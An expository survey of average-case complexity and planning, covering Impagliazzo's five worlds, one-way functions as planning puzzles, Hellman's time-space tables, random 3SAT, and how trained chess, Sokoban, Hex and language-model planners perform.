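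Which instances are typical depends on how the formulas are chosen. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the 960 possible clauses that combine three of ten variables, and include the clause if the coin lands heads. Each assignment makes 120 of these clauses false, so it satisfies the formula only if the coins for all 120 land tails. There are 1,024 assignments, so the formula is satisfiable with probability at most 1,024 × 2⁻¹²⁰ = 2⁻¹¹⁰. The goal is therefore almost never reachable, and a policy that did nothing would almost never miss a reachable one.

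### Efficient on average

Some NP-complete problems are easy on typical inputs. *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (Hirahara, 2021) gives the example of finding a path that visits every point of a network exactly once. On random networks, known algorithms take linear time on average.

Leonid Levin laid the foundations of a general theory of average-case complexity in 1986. The theory studies a problem together with a distribution that gives the probability of each input. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) shows why "easy" can't simply mean a polynomial average running time. Suppose a program takes *n*² steps on every input of *n* bits except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. If all inputs are equally likely, the average is about *n*² + 1. On a slower type of machine that squares every running time, the average becomes about *n*⁴ + 2ⁿ,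 although the program still takes exponential time on only one input.

Levin's definition allows long running times as long as they are rare enough. In the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan use, an algorithm is efficient on average if, for some constant *c* > 0, the probability that it takes more than *T* steps is at most

poly(n) / T^c.

A second type of definition fixes the running time and allows wrong answers on a small share of inputs. It suits compact policies, which always answer quickly but may fail.

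The theory also has to restrict the distributions, because allowing all of them would erase the difference between average-case and worst-case difficulty. Levin found a single distribution under which every NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. Researchers usually consider samplable distributions, which an efficient program can sample from using random bits. For example, an efficient program that creates random video game levels defines a samplable distribution.

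### Five possible worlds

In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what researchers can prove. The table applies them to the 3SAT structures. An algorithm counts as efficient here even if it needs polynomial-length advice, so the last column covers policies from any source.

| World | What is true there | Compact policies for the 3SAT structures |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | NP problems are easy in the worst case | Complete policies exist |
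| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | For every samplable distribution, some policy almost always succeeds |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | For some distributions, every policy often fails |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Every policy often fails, even on formulas generated together with a solution |
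| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | As in Minicrypt |

A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm inverts it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. Pessiland has hard puzzles but no one-way functions, so nobody there can efficiently generate hard puzzles along with their solutions. If an efficient program could turn random bits into a hard puzzle and its solution, the function from those bits to the puzzle would be one-way, because anyone who found bits that produce the puzzle could run the program on them and read off the solution.

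The theorem against compact policies assumes only that we don't live in Algorithmica. It would therefore hold in Heuristica, even though a policy there could solve nearly every formula that any efficient program generates.

### Many hard cases in PSPACE

Babai, Fortnow, Nisan and Wigderson showed in 1993 that, for PSPACE, worst-case hardness carries over to many inputs. This is why small policies can fail from a non-negligible share of states in the games against chance that Allender and colleagues constructed.

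The method turns a yes-or-no problem into a polynomial and uses answers at random points to recover the answer at any chosen point. For example, the AND of two bits equals the polynomial x₁ × x₂ when both variables are 0 or 1. We can also evaluate the polynomial at other points, working modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7.

Suppose we want the value at (1, 1) from a program that is usually right but may be wrong exactly there. Pick a random direction, say (2, 6), and take one, two and three steps from (1, 1) in that direction:

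| Steps | Point | Value of x₁ × x₂ modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 6) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 5) | 0 |

Along a line, this polynomial has degree at most 2, so three values determine it. The value at the start is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 0 − 6 + 0 = −6, which is 1 modulo 7, the correct value. Each of the three points is individually uniformly random, so a program that is correct on most points is likely to be correct on all three.

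A function of *n* bits becomes a polynomial of degree at most *n*, so the procedure evaluates the circuit at *n* + 1 points. For 100 bits, a circuit that is wrong at fewer than one in 303 of all points is correct at all 101 evaluated points with probability at least 2/3, whatever the original input. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as we like. So if no small circuit solves the original problem on every input, every small circuit must be wrong at no less than 1/(3(*n* + 1)) of all points.

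Computing the polynomial means adding up one term for each of the 2ⁿ settings of the bits. This takes exponential time but little memory, so the new problem is still in PSPACE. The same idea applies to the planning structures in which a plan starts by committing to a machine's answer. If the machine computes the digits of such a polynomial and PSPACE is not in P/poly, every compact policy commits to the wrong answer in a non-negligible share of initial states.

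### Why the method fails for NP

For an NP problem, the sum over 2ⁿ settings seems to lead to a problem outside NP, and nobody has found a replacement that avoids this. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) restates a theorem by Bogdanov and Trevisan that explains part of the difficulty. Suppose a reduction solves an NP-complete problem on every input by querying any program that solves some NP problem on average. If the reduction can choose all its queries in advance, as the polynomial method does, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

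An earlier and more limited theorem by Feigenbaum and Fortnow shows how this can happen. Suppose the questions have the same distribution for all formulas of a given length. A verifier could then use the reduction to check that a formula is unsatisfiable:

1. The verifier runs the reduction many times and sends all the questions to a powerful but untrusted prover.
2. The prover must return a proof for every question whose answer is "yes". It can't fake these proofs, so it can cheat only by withholding some.
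3. The verifier knows from its advice what share of the questions should have the answer "yes". If the prover withholds many proofs, the count comes out too low.

An accepted set of answers is therefore mostly correct, and so is the majority result of the reduction. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short proofs that a verifier with advice could check, which would cause the collapse.

The theorem doesn't rule out reductions that choose later questions after seeing earlier answers, or arguments that use the average-case program's code or speed. One argument of the second kind, by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, finds hard inputs for any fixed algorithm. The statement "this solver fails on some satisfiable formula of length *n*" is in NP, so it translates into a formula. If the statement is true, either the solver finds a satisfying assignment, which encodes an input on which it fails,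 or it fails on this formula. However, the hard inputs depend on the solver, so the argument doesn't give one distribution that is hard for every solver.

The most significant recent progress is Hirahara's proof that if some problem in the polynomial hierarchy takes more than 2^O(*n*/log *n*) time in the worst case, then some problem in the hierarchy is hard on average. He also proved that some NP problem is hard on average if there is a similarly hard problem whose "yes" inputs each have exactly one proof. His argument relies on the speed of a supposed average-case algorithm, which it composes with itself about log *n* times.

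These theorems do not settle the question for 3SAT, because 3SAT isn't hard enough to satisfy the assumption. Writing down a formula with *m* clauses takes about *m* log *m* bits, and trying all assignments takes 2^O(*m*) time, so exhaustive search runs in 2^O(*n*/log *n*) time, where *n* is the length of the input.

It is not known whether the problems in the hierarchy would all be easy in the worst case if they were all easy on average. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that this question is equivalent to one about estimating the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. They also showed that proof techniques cannot settle the question if they work equally well when all algorithms can consult an arbitrary oracle.

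For a few problems in NP, solving random instances would solve the worst ones too. Holenstein and Künzler describe lattice problems with this property, such as approximating the shortest vector in a regular grid of points. But the worst-case versions of these problems belong to both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, so they are unlikely to be NP-hard.

### A puzzle that is almost always too hard

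Cryptography relies on problems that are hard on typical instances, and a one-way function can be translated directly into a planning problem. Multiplication is a familiar candidate for a one-way function. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but recovering the two primes from 8,051 is harder, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this for random primes with hundreds of digits.

In the planning version, an agent sees *y* = *f*(*x*) for a random *x* that it doesn't know. It sets the bits of its own guess and then runs *f* on the guess. Suppose a circuit with *s* gates computes *f* on *n* bits. The actions are:

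| Action | Requires | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Set bit *i* of the guess to 0 or to 1 | no value for bit *i* yet | the chosen value |
| Compute a gate | values for the gate's inputs | the gate's value |
| Match output bit *j* | a computed value that equals bit *j* of *y* | *match*(*j*) |

The goal is for every *match*(*j*) to be true. For a given *n*, the atoms, actions and goal are fixed, and only *y* differs between initial states. If *y* also has *n* bits, every instance has a plan of at most 2*n* + *s* steps that sets the bits to *x*, computes the gates and matches the outputs.

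A policy that reaches the goal produces a guess *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) = *y*, so its rollout inverts *f*. If the policy is compact, the rollout takes polynomial time. If *f* is one-way even against algorithms with polynomial-length advice, every compact policy therefore succeeds with negligible probability, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/*n*ᵏ for every fixed *k*. A compact policy fails on nearly all instances, even though every instance has a short plan.

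Like the commitment to "yes" or "no", the agent's guess must be irreversible. If one action cleared the guess and all computed values, a small policy could count through the guesses in binary and test each one. That policy would be complete but would take about 2ⁿ attempts.

The assumption is stronger than the one behind the original theorem. One-way functions can't exist if P = NP, but nobody has derived their existence from P ≠ NP. In *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, Ilango and Lombardi discuss a route through indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. If such obfuscation is possible and satisfiability is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist. But Ilango and Lombardi note that this argument seems circular, because all known constructions with a given level of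 security rest on assumptions that already imply equally strong average-case hardness in NP.

### What a stored table can do

A policy prepared for one function *f* can store information about it. In 1980, Martin Hellman found a way to combine a table with some computation at run time. Suppose *f* maps 10¹² possible inputs (about 40 bits) to 10¹² possible outputs and behaves like a random function. Trying every input takes up to 10¹² evaluations, and a table of all the answers has about 10¹² entries. Hellman's method needs only about 10⁸ of each:

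1. Start from a random value and apply *f* 10,000 times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Store only the first and last values of this chain.
2. Build 10,000 such chains, which form one table.
3. To invert *y*, apply *f* repeatedly until the result matches the end of a stored chain. Then go to the start of that chain and apply *f* until *y* appears. The value just before *y* is the answer.

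Adding more chains to the same table soon stops helping, because two chains that meet follow the same path from then on. Hellman therefore uses 10,000 tables, each relabeling the outputs of *f* differently. Together, the tables cover a constant share of all values. They store 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ chains, and searching them takes 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ evaluations.

In general, *t* tables with *m* chains of length *t* take space *S* ≈ *mt* and time *T* ≈ *t*². Chains in a table start to meet too often once *mt*² exceeds the number of inputs, *N*. Setting *mt*² = *N* gives Hellman's trade-off, up to logarithmic factors:

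S² × T = N².

When space and time are equal, both are about *N*^(2/3). Fiat and Naor later extended the method to every function, with the trade-off *S*³ × *T* = *N*³. *Function Inversion Reporting* (2026) still uses this as the general trade-off. *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (2025) mentions an improvement when space is much smaller than time.

*The Function-Inversion Problem* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2019) compares Hellman's method with a limit that Andrew Yao proved in 1990. Under this limit, any method that uses *f* only by evaluating it needs *S* × *T* to be at least about *N*, so if *S* and *T* are equal, each must be at least about *N*^(1/2).

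| Input bits | Evaluations without a table | Space and time with Hellman's method | Yao's lower limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Stored tables therefore make a large difference at 40 bits, where they would fit on a laptop. But the time and memory required still grow exponentially with the number of bits, and building the tables takes about *N* evaluations. According to *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025), the gap between Hellman's method and Yao's limit remains open. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan show that raising Yao's limit would also prove new circuit lower bounds, which may explain the lack of progress.

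Hellman's method also needs depth, because each value in a chain depends on the one before. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan report that no known method makes all its evaluations of *f* at once and still keeps both space and time well below *N*. A shallow network that can't follow long chains may therefore gain much less from stored tables.

### Training without reward

An agent that learns by trial and error, rewarded only at the goal, would make no progress on this puzzle until it first reached the goal, because every earlier attempt would earn the same zero reward. With 40 bits and a one-to-one function, a random guess succeeds about once in 1.1 × 10¹² attempts. At a million attempts per second, the first reward takes about 13 days on average. With 64 bits, it takes more than half a million years.

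Lack of reward does not rule out a small policy, though. A tiny policy can open a lock with a fixed 64-bit code by entering the code, but if one wrong bit ends the attempt, trial and error takes just as long to find that policy. Training can fail on the lock because the policy is hard to find, whereas the one-way function has no good compact policy.

A single demonstration is enough to learn the lock's code, because a successful run shows all of it. For the one-way function, a trainer can produce as many demonstrations as needed by choosing *x* first and computing *y* = *f*(*x*). But with 40 bits, a network could memorize the answers to only about one in a million instances from a million demonstrations. If *f* is one-way, no compact policy learned from demonstrations does well on new instances once *n* is large enough.

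A trainer could also begin with easier states in which all but *k* bits of the guess are correct. An agent that can test a million guesses before it acts can handle *k* = 20. Its early rewards would make the training seem to be going well. But each additional missing bit doubles the number of guesses, so practice with 20 missing bits would not teach the agent a method that works for 60.

### Random formulas and random planning problems

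Puzzles built from one-way functions are hard by design. Random 3SAT formulas are a more neutral test, and their difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. A random clause with three different variables rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so with *n* variables and *m* clauses the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2^n × (7/8)^m.

The expected number of satisfying assignments for a random 3-SAT formula falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, so well above that ratio almost all formulas are unsatisfiable. In experiments, the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable comes earlier, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, or 427 clauses for 100 variables. Solvers quickly find a satisfying assignment when there are far fewer clauses, and run into contradictions early when there are far more. The slowest cases cluster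 around the change.

Bogdanov and Trevisan note that researchers believe random 3SAT is hard for certain numbers of clauses, but no theorem derives this hardness from a standard assumption. A polynomial-time algorithm that solves nearly all random 3SAT formulas with 4.27 clauses per variable would not contradict P ≠ NP.

Random planning problems are also mostly easy when there are few or many actions. In 1996, Bylander analysed STRIPS problems with randomly chosen preconditions and effects. With few actions, a simple algorithm can show for most problems that no plan exists, and with many actions, a simple algorithm finds a plan for most of them.

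One simple test is whether every unmet goal has an action that achieves it. With 100 atoms, 50 unmet goals, and actions that each make two random atoms true or false, a given action achieves a given goal with probability 1/100. If there are 200 actions, on average about 50 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 6.7 goals have no action that achieves them, so hardly any problem has a plan. With 1,000 actions, the average falls to 0.002.

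In experiments on the region in between, published in 2004, Rintanen found that a planner that translates planning into satisfiability did better than two heuristic-search planners. So a region that is hard for one type of planner may be easier for another, and the results do not show that every compact policy fails there.

Random instances are also a poor model of the tasks people usually set. The blocks world and the other domains with small policies have regularities that a random set of actions lacks. Cryptographic puzzles have hidden structure that makes them harder than most random problems.

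### From growing sizes to a fixed size

Like the worst-case theorem, a result about typical instances sets no limit at any particular size. It would still be true if perfect policies existed for every size up to a million.

Running times of known algorithms give a rough idea of scale. Randomized algorithms for 3SAT have proven worst-case running times of about 1.307ⁿ, ignoring smaller factors:

| Variables | Steps | Time at a billion steps per second |
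|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 × 10⁵ | under a millisecond |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹¹ | about 7 minutes |
| 200 | 1.8 × 10²³ | about 6 million years |
| 300 | about 10³⁵ | about 2 × 10¹⁸ years |

These are worst-case upper bounds. Practical solvers handle many formulas with far more variables, and someone may find a faster algorithm. For formulas with fewer than about 200 variables, a compact policy that takes *n*¹⁰ steps would be slower than the exponential algorithm.

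The exponential time hypothesis, a sharper assumption, gives more precise predictions. It conjectures that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^o(*n*) time, where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Bäckström and Jonsson prove in *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* that, under this hypothesis, almost all the planning problems Bylander classified as NP-hard take exponential time in the number of atoms. Under a stronger version of the hypothesis, planning with *v* atoms takes about 2ᵛ steps even if every action has a single effect. They also show that finding a minimum-cost plan becomes much faster for three classes of planning problems once the number of actions grows more slowly than the number of atoms.

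Still, these bounds hold only for sufficiently large problems, and they apply to algorithms that receive the planning structure as part of the input. A policy prepared for one structure could be faster, as Hellman's tables show.

At a fixed size, the best evidence comes from how well specific attacks work. AES-128, a widely used encryption method, has a 128-bit key. A planning problem could give the agent the encrypted version of a fixed message and require it to set the bits of the key. Ilango and Lombardi put the best known attack without stored tables at about 2^126.1 steps, and Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan put Hellman's method at about 2^86 in both space and time.

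Suppose a policy for this problem stores 2⁴⁰ chains of length 2⁴⁰ in one table. The table takes about 35 terabytes, and each attempt takes about 10¹² encryptions. The chains cover at most 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ keys, so the policy finds the key at most about once in 280 trillion attempts. A better attack on AES could raise that rate, and no theorem rules one out.

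## How far do trained networks get on hard planning tasks?

Researchers have trained networks on several games and puzzles that become very hard as the board grows. Deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete. So is deciding who wins from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Chess on an *n* × *n* board is harder if the rules allow games of any length. It is complete for the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, although nobody has proved that it has no small circuits.

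The networks, however, play on boards of one size or a limited range of sizes. Chess on an 8 × 8 board is a finite problem that some circuit solves perfectly, so even a network that never made a mistake would not contradict the theorem against compact policies. Mistakes do not confirm the theorem either, because a network can fail when training does not find good weights as well as when the network is too small. Experiments that change the training but keep the network's size fixed help to tell these causes apart.

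### Chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. They took positions from 10 million human games and gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to rate each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. The largest network has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It rates each legal move in a separate pass and plays the highest-rated one.

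The network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the result. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every point the opponent scores.

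Ruoss and colleagues describe the play against humans as grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid that label for such networks because ratings depend on the pool of players and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. They found only five games outside online play, all wins by a later network against a player rated above 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

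The network also had some help on Lichess. Its input leaves out earlier positions, so extra code checked whether a move would cause a draw by repetition. In won positions, the network often gave several moves the highest possible rating and switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, so when its top five moves all had ratings above 99 percent, Stockfish checked them and chose one. This problem resembles the policy that keeps switching *q* on and off, because a policy can choose a winning move every time and still never win if it rates moves by the chance of winning, which doesn't measure progress.

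Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in smaller networks while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 55 percent with two layers, 41 percent with four, 81 percent with 16 and 80 percent with 32. Because accuracy fell between two and four layers, the results probably reflect differences in how well training worked as well as depth.

### Stronger play from a single pass

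Later networks play better with far less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe Leela-CF, a transformer with 191 million parameters that they built for Leela Chess Zero. This open-source program is modelled on AlphaZero and normally combines a network with tree search. Leela-CF treats each square as a token and adapts its attention mechanism to how pieces move. It learned from games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions before each move.

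Leela-CF can choose a move in one pass, or it can rate the position after each legal move, which amounts to a search one move deep. Monroe and colleagues compared both versions with the older network:

| Network | Passes per move | Arithmetic operations per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest | one per legal move | 427 billion | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Leela-CF | one | 7.6 billion | 2374 | 93.5% |
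| Leela-CF | one per legal move | 152 billion | 2466 | 97.2% |

In a single pass, Leela-CF matches or slightly exceeds the older network's playing strength with 1/56 of the computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that an earlier design with 6 million parameters reached a rating of 2105 using 214 million operations per move. Such rapid gains in efficiency are a reason not to treat one network's weaknesses as evidence that no network of its size could do better.

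Search during play still helps a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an earlier Leela network had a rating of 2292 when it chose moves in one pass. With a tree search of 400 simulations per move, its rating rose to 2858 and its puzzle accuracy rose from 88.6 to 99.6 percent. With a 566-point advantage, the version with search should score about 96 percent against the version without it.

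In some positions, a single pass through a network also does better than an enormous search. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but could set up a fortress, a defence that the opponent cannot break through. Monroe and Chalmers report that their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and rated the position as probably drawn. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still judged Leela's position to be clearly lost. The example shows that a learned rule can capture something that a search would take far too long to discover, but Monroe and Chalmers chose it to illustrate their network's strengths, so it does not show how often this happens.

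### Longer mates

Miłosz and colleagues tested Leela-CF on positions with a forced mate, in which one side can checkmate within a given number of its own moves whatever the opponent does. The network made a new pass for each move, and a position counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. The last column is a rough estimate of how often the network found the first move:

| Moves to mate | Positions | Solved | Estimated success on the first move |
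|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 4,465 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

A longer mate requires more correct moves, so the success rate would fall even if every move were equally difficult. The estimate corrects for this by dividing each success rate by the one in the row above. This assumes that after a correct first move, the rest of the mate is as hard as an average mate of its length. On this estimate, the first move becomes harder to find as the mate gets longer.

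A network with a fixed number of layers might well behave this way, but its size does not explain all the failures. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network further by letting it play against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 81 percent of the mates in four. They also trained a copy only on puzzles, and it solved 68 percent of those rated 2400 or higher, compared with 60 percent for the original. The architecture had not changed, so at least some of the original failures came from training.

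The copy trained on puzzles became a much weaker player, with a rating about 258 points below the original's. Success on hard puzzles is therefore a poor measure of how well a network plays whole games. In 71 percent of the puzzles the original network failed, it gave the correct move the second-highest probability.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that finds a checkmate in a single pass might recognize a familiar pattern or work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves inside an earlier Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn.

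Their main method copies part of the network's internal state from one run to another:

1. They change the board slightly, for example by adding a piece. They choose a change that strongly affects the network's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. They run the network on both boards.
3. They repeat the run on the original board, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
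4. They measure how much the probability of the correct first move falls.

The square where the third move will land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential square in each puzzle, apart from the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

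They also found an attention head, one of the network's units for passing information between squares, that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. A simple model given the network's activations could predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

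Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the network solves and that probably require look-ahead, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. Search also requires comparing alternative lines of play, not just following one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so depends strongly on the position.

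Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) converted the activations after each layer of the same network into a choice of move. The moves chosen after the eleventh layer give a rating of 1082, compared with 2268 for the full network. But in some puzzles, the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer and not in the final output.

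Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on them. The effects were similar but somewhat smaller. In 87 percent of the puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When they adjusted its activations to counteract a bias toward safe play in the later layers, it solved 71.7 percent of them.

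So even when a network looks ahead, the look-ahead may not determine its move. In the forgotten puzzles, the network computed the right answer before giving a wrong one, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of a limit on what a network can compute.

### Sokoban without a planner

Sokoban boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 10 × 10 puzzles with four boxes. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards, and the best ones had no planner or built-in search.

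Their most successful design, called DRC, keeps a memory laid out like the board and updates it before each action. DRC(3,3) has three layers of memory and runs through all of them three times per action. It is therefore not a reactive policy in the strict sense, although the theorem against compact policies still covers it. After a billion steps of training, the results on new puzzles were:

| Network | Memory between actions | Puzzles solved |
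|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | yes | 99% |
| Deep feedforward network | no | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | no | 92% |

Guez and colleagues also trained a small DRC whose memory they erased before every action, and it solved about 95 percent of puzzles of this kind. Purely reactive networks therefore did nearly as well as the best network with memory.

The puzzles are small by the standards of complexity theory. Even if all 100 squares were open, four boxes and a player could be arranged in only about 376 million ways. A program that checked a million arrangements per second could get through them all in just over six minutes. A network's task is harder in one respect, because the same weights must work for every layout of walls. But high scores at this size do not show how the necessary computation grows with board size.

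Guez and colleagues also built harder sets from puzzles that earlier networks had failed to solve. On the medium set, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5 percent, and a version with nine memory layers, run once per action, solved 94 percent. The nine-layer network solved 80 percent of the hard set in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 percent of the hard set but took ten hours. More computation solved more puzzles here, though the two methods also used different networks.

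The networks were also tested on puzzles with more boxes than they had seen in training. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for the small version. So the larger network had learned something that carried over to new puzzles, at least on a board of the same size.

### Plans inside the Sokoban networks

Extra computation before the first action also helped. Guez and colleagues made trained DRC networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle while the networks kept updating their memory. This raised the success rate on medium puzzles by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. The gain suggests that the DRC networks compute their plans over several steps.

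Later studies looked for these plans directly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found a representation of future actions in both the large and the small DRC network, and both refined it during the extra steps. The small network's plans covered only the near future, which fits its poor results on puzzles that require long-term planning. The networks also learned to walk in circles before an important move, which does no harm and gives them more steps in which to compute.

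*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decoded plans from a DRC network's memory by testing, for each square, whether the memory represented the player's future movement there and the direction a box would be pushed. In some puzzles, even the first layer of memory contained a complete plan for the level. The plans changed over time, and the network sometimes seemed to go through variations, which the study describes as suggestive of search.

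*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a more detailed account of DRC(3,3). Many parts of the network's memory, called path channels, represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, soon or later. Groups of weights called plan extension kernels extend these paths from one square to the next.

These studies give stronger evidence of internal planning than success rates do, because they find representations of future actions that change before the agent acts. They do not show that Sokoban puzzles of this size require such planning. The feedforward networks solved up to 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles without carrying a plan from one action to the next, although they may also compute plans within a single pass.

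### Exchanging training for search in Hex

The chess results suggest that a network can learn during training to do some of the work of a search program. An AlphaZero-style program can be improved by training its network longer or by letting it search more before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the tradeoff between the two by training many such programs to play Hex on boards of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with roughly a tenth of the computation per move.

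*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that the search in one of these programs takes about 4.12 million arithmetic operations for each position it adds to the search tree. During training, the search added 64 positions per move, which took about 264 million operations.

Suppose a program of this kind has to search 1,000 positions per move to reach a certain strength. If the exchange rate is exactly ten to one, the costs are:

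| Training computation | Positions searched per move | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| original amount | 1,000 | 4.12 billion |
| 10 times as much | 100 | 412 million |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 41.2 million |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 | 4.12 million |

In the last row, the program hardly searches, so its choice of move depends almost entirely on the network. The extra training is worthwhile only if the program plays enough moves. If training takes 10¹⁵ operations and each move takes 10⁹, training ten times as long adds 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves 9 × 10⁸ per move, so the savings match the extra training after 10 million moves.

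This finding supports Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that a heavily trained network may rely less on search when it runs. Jones also found that the computation needed grows exponentially with both the desired strength and the board size. Moving computation from play to training therefore did not remove the exponential growth. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well, but measurements on a limited range of board sizes cannot prove that this growth continues beyond that range.

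### Language models as planners

Language models receive the rules of a planning problem as text, so one model can attempt problems from many domains. In this respect they are more like a general planner than a policy trained for one structure and goal. They also usually write a whole plan before anyone carries it out.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 from each of eight domains. Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The tasks were much larger than those in PlanBench, a common earlier test for language models. According to Corrêa and colleagues, PlanBench's blocks-world tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The new blocks-world tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed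 1,000 steps.

They also tested versions in which random strings replaced the names of all objects, facts and actions. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, but it removes clues that a language model could take from words such as "truck" or "unload". The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved:

| System | Long reasoning before the answer? | Original names | Random names |
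|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | – | 234 | 234 |

The models that answered immediately did far worse, but the models also differ in age, size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Even an immediate answer takes one pass for every token of the plan, and the reasoning models make many more passes. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, particularly on tasks with random names. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what a fixed-depth network can do in one pass.

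In chess, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles used by Ruoss and colleagues by continuing a written record of the game without reasoning first. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reported that no language model was known to have reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words.

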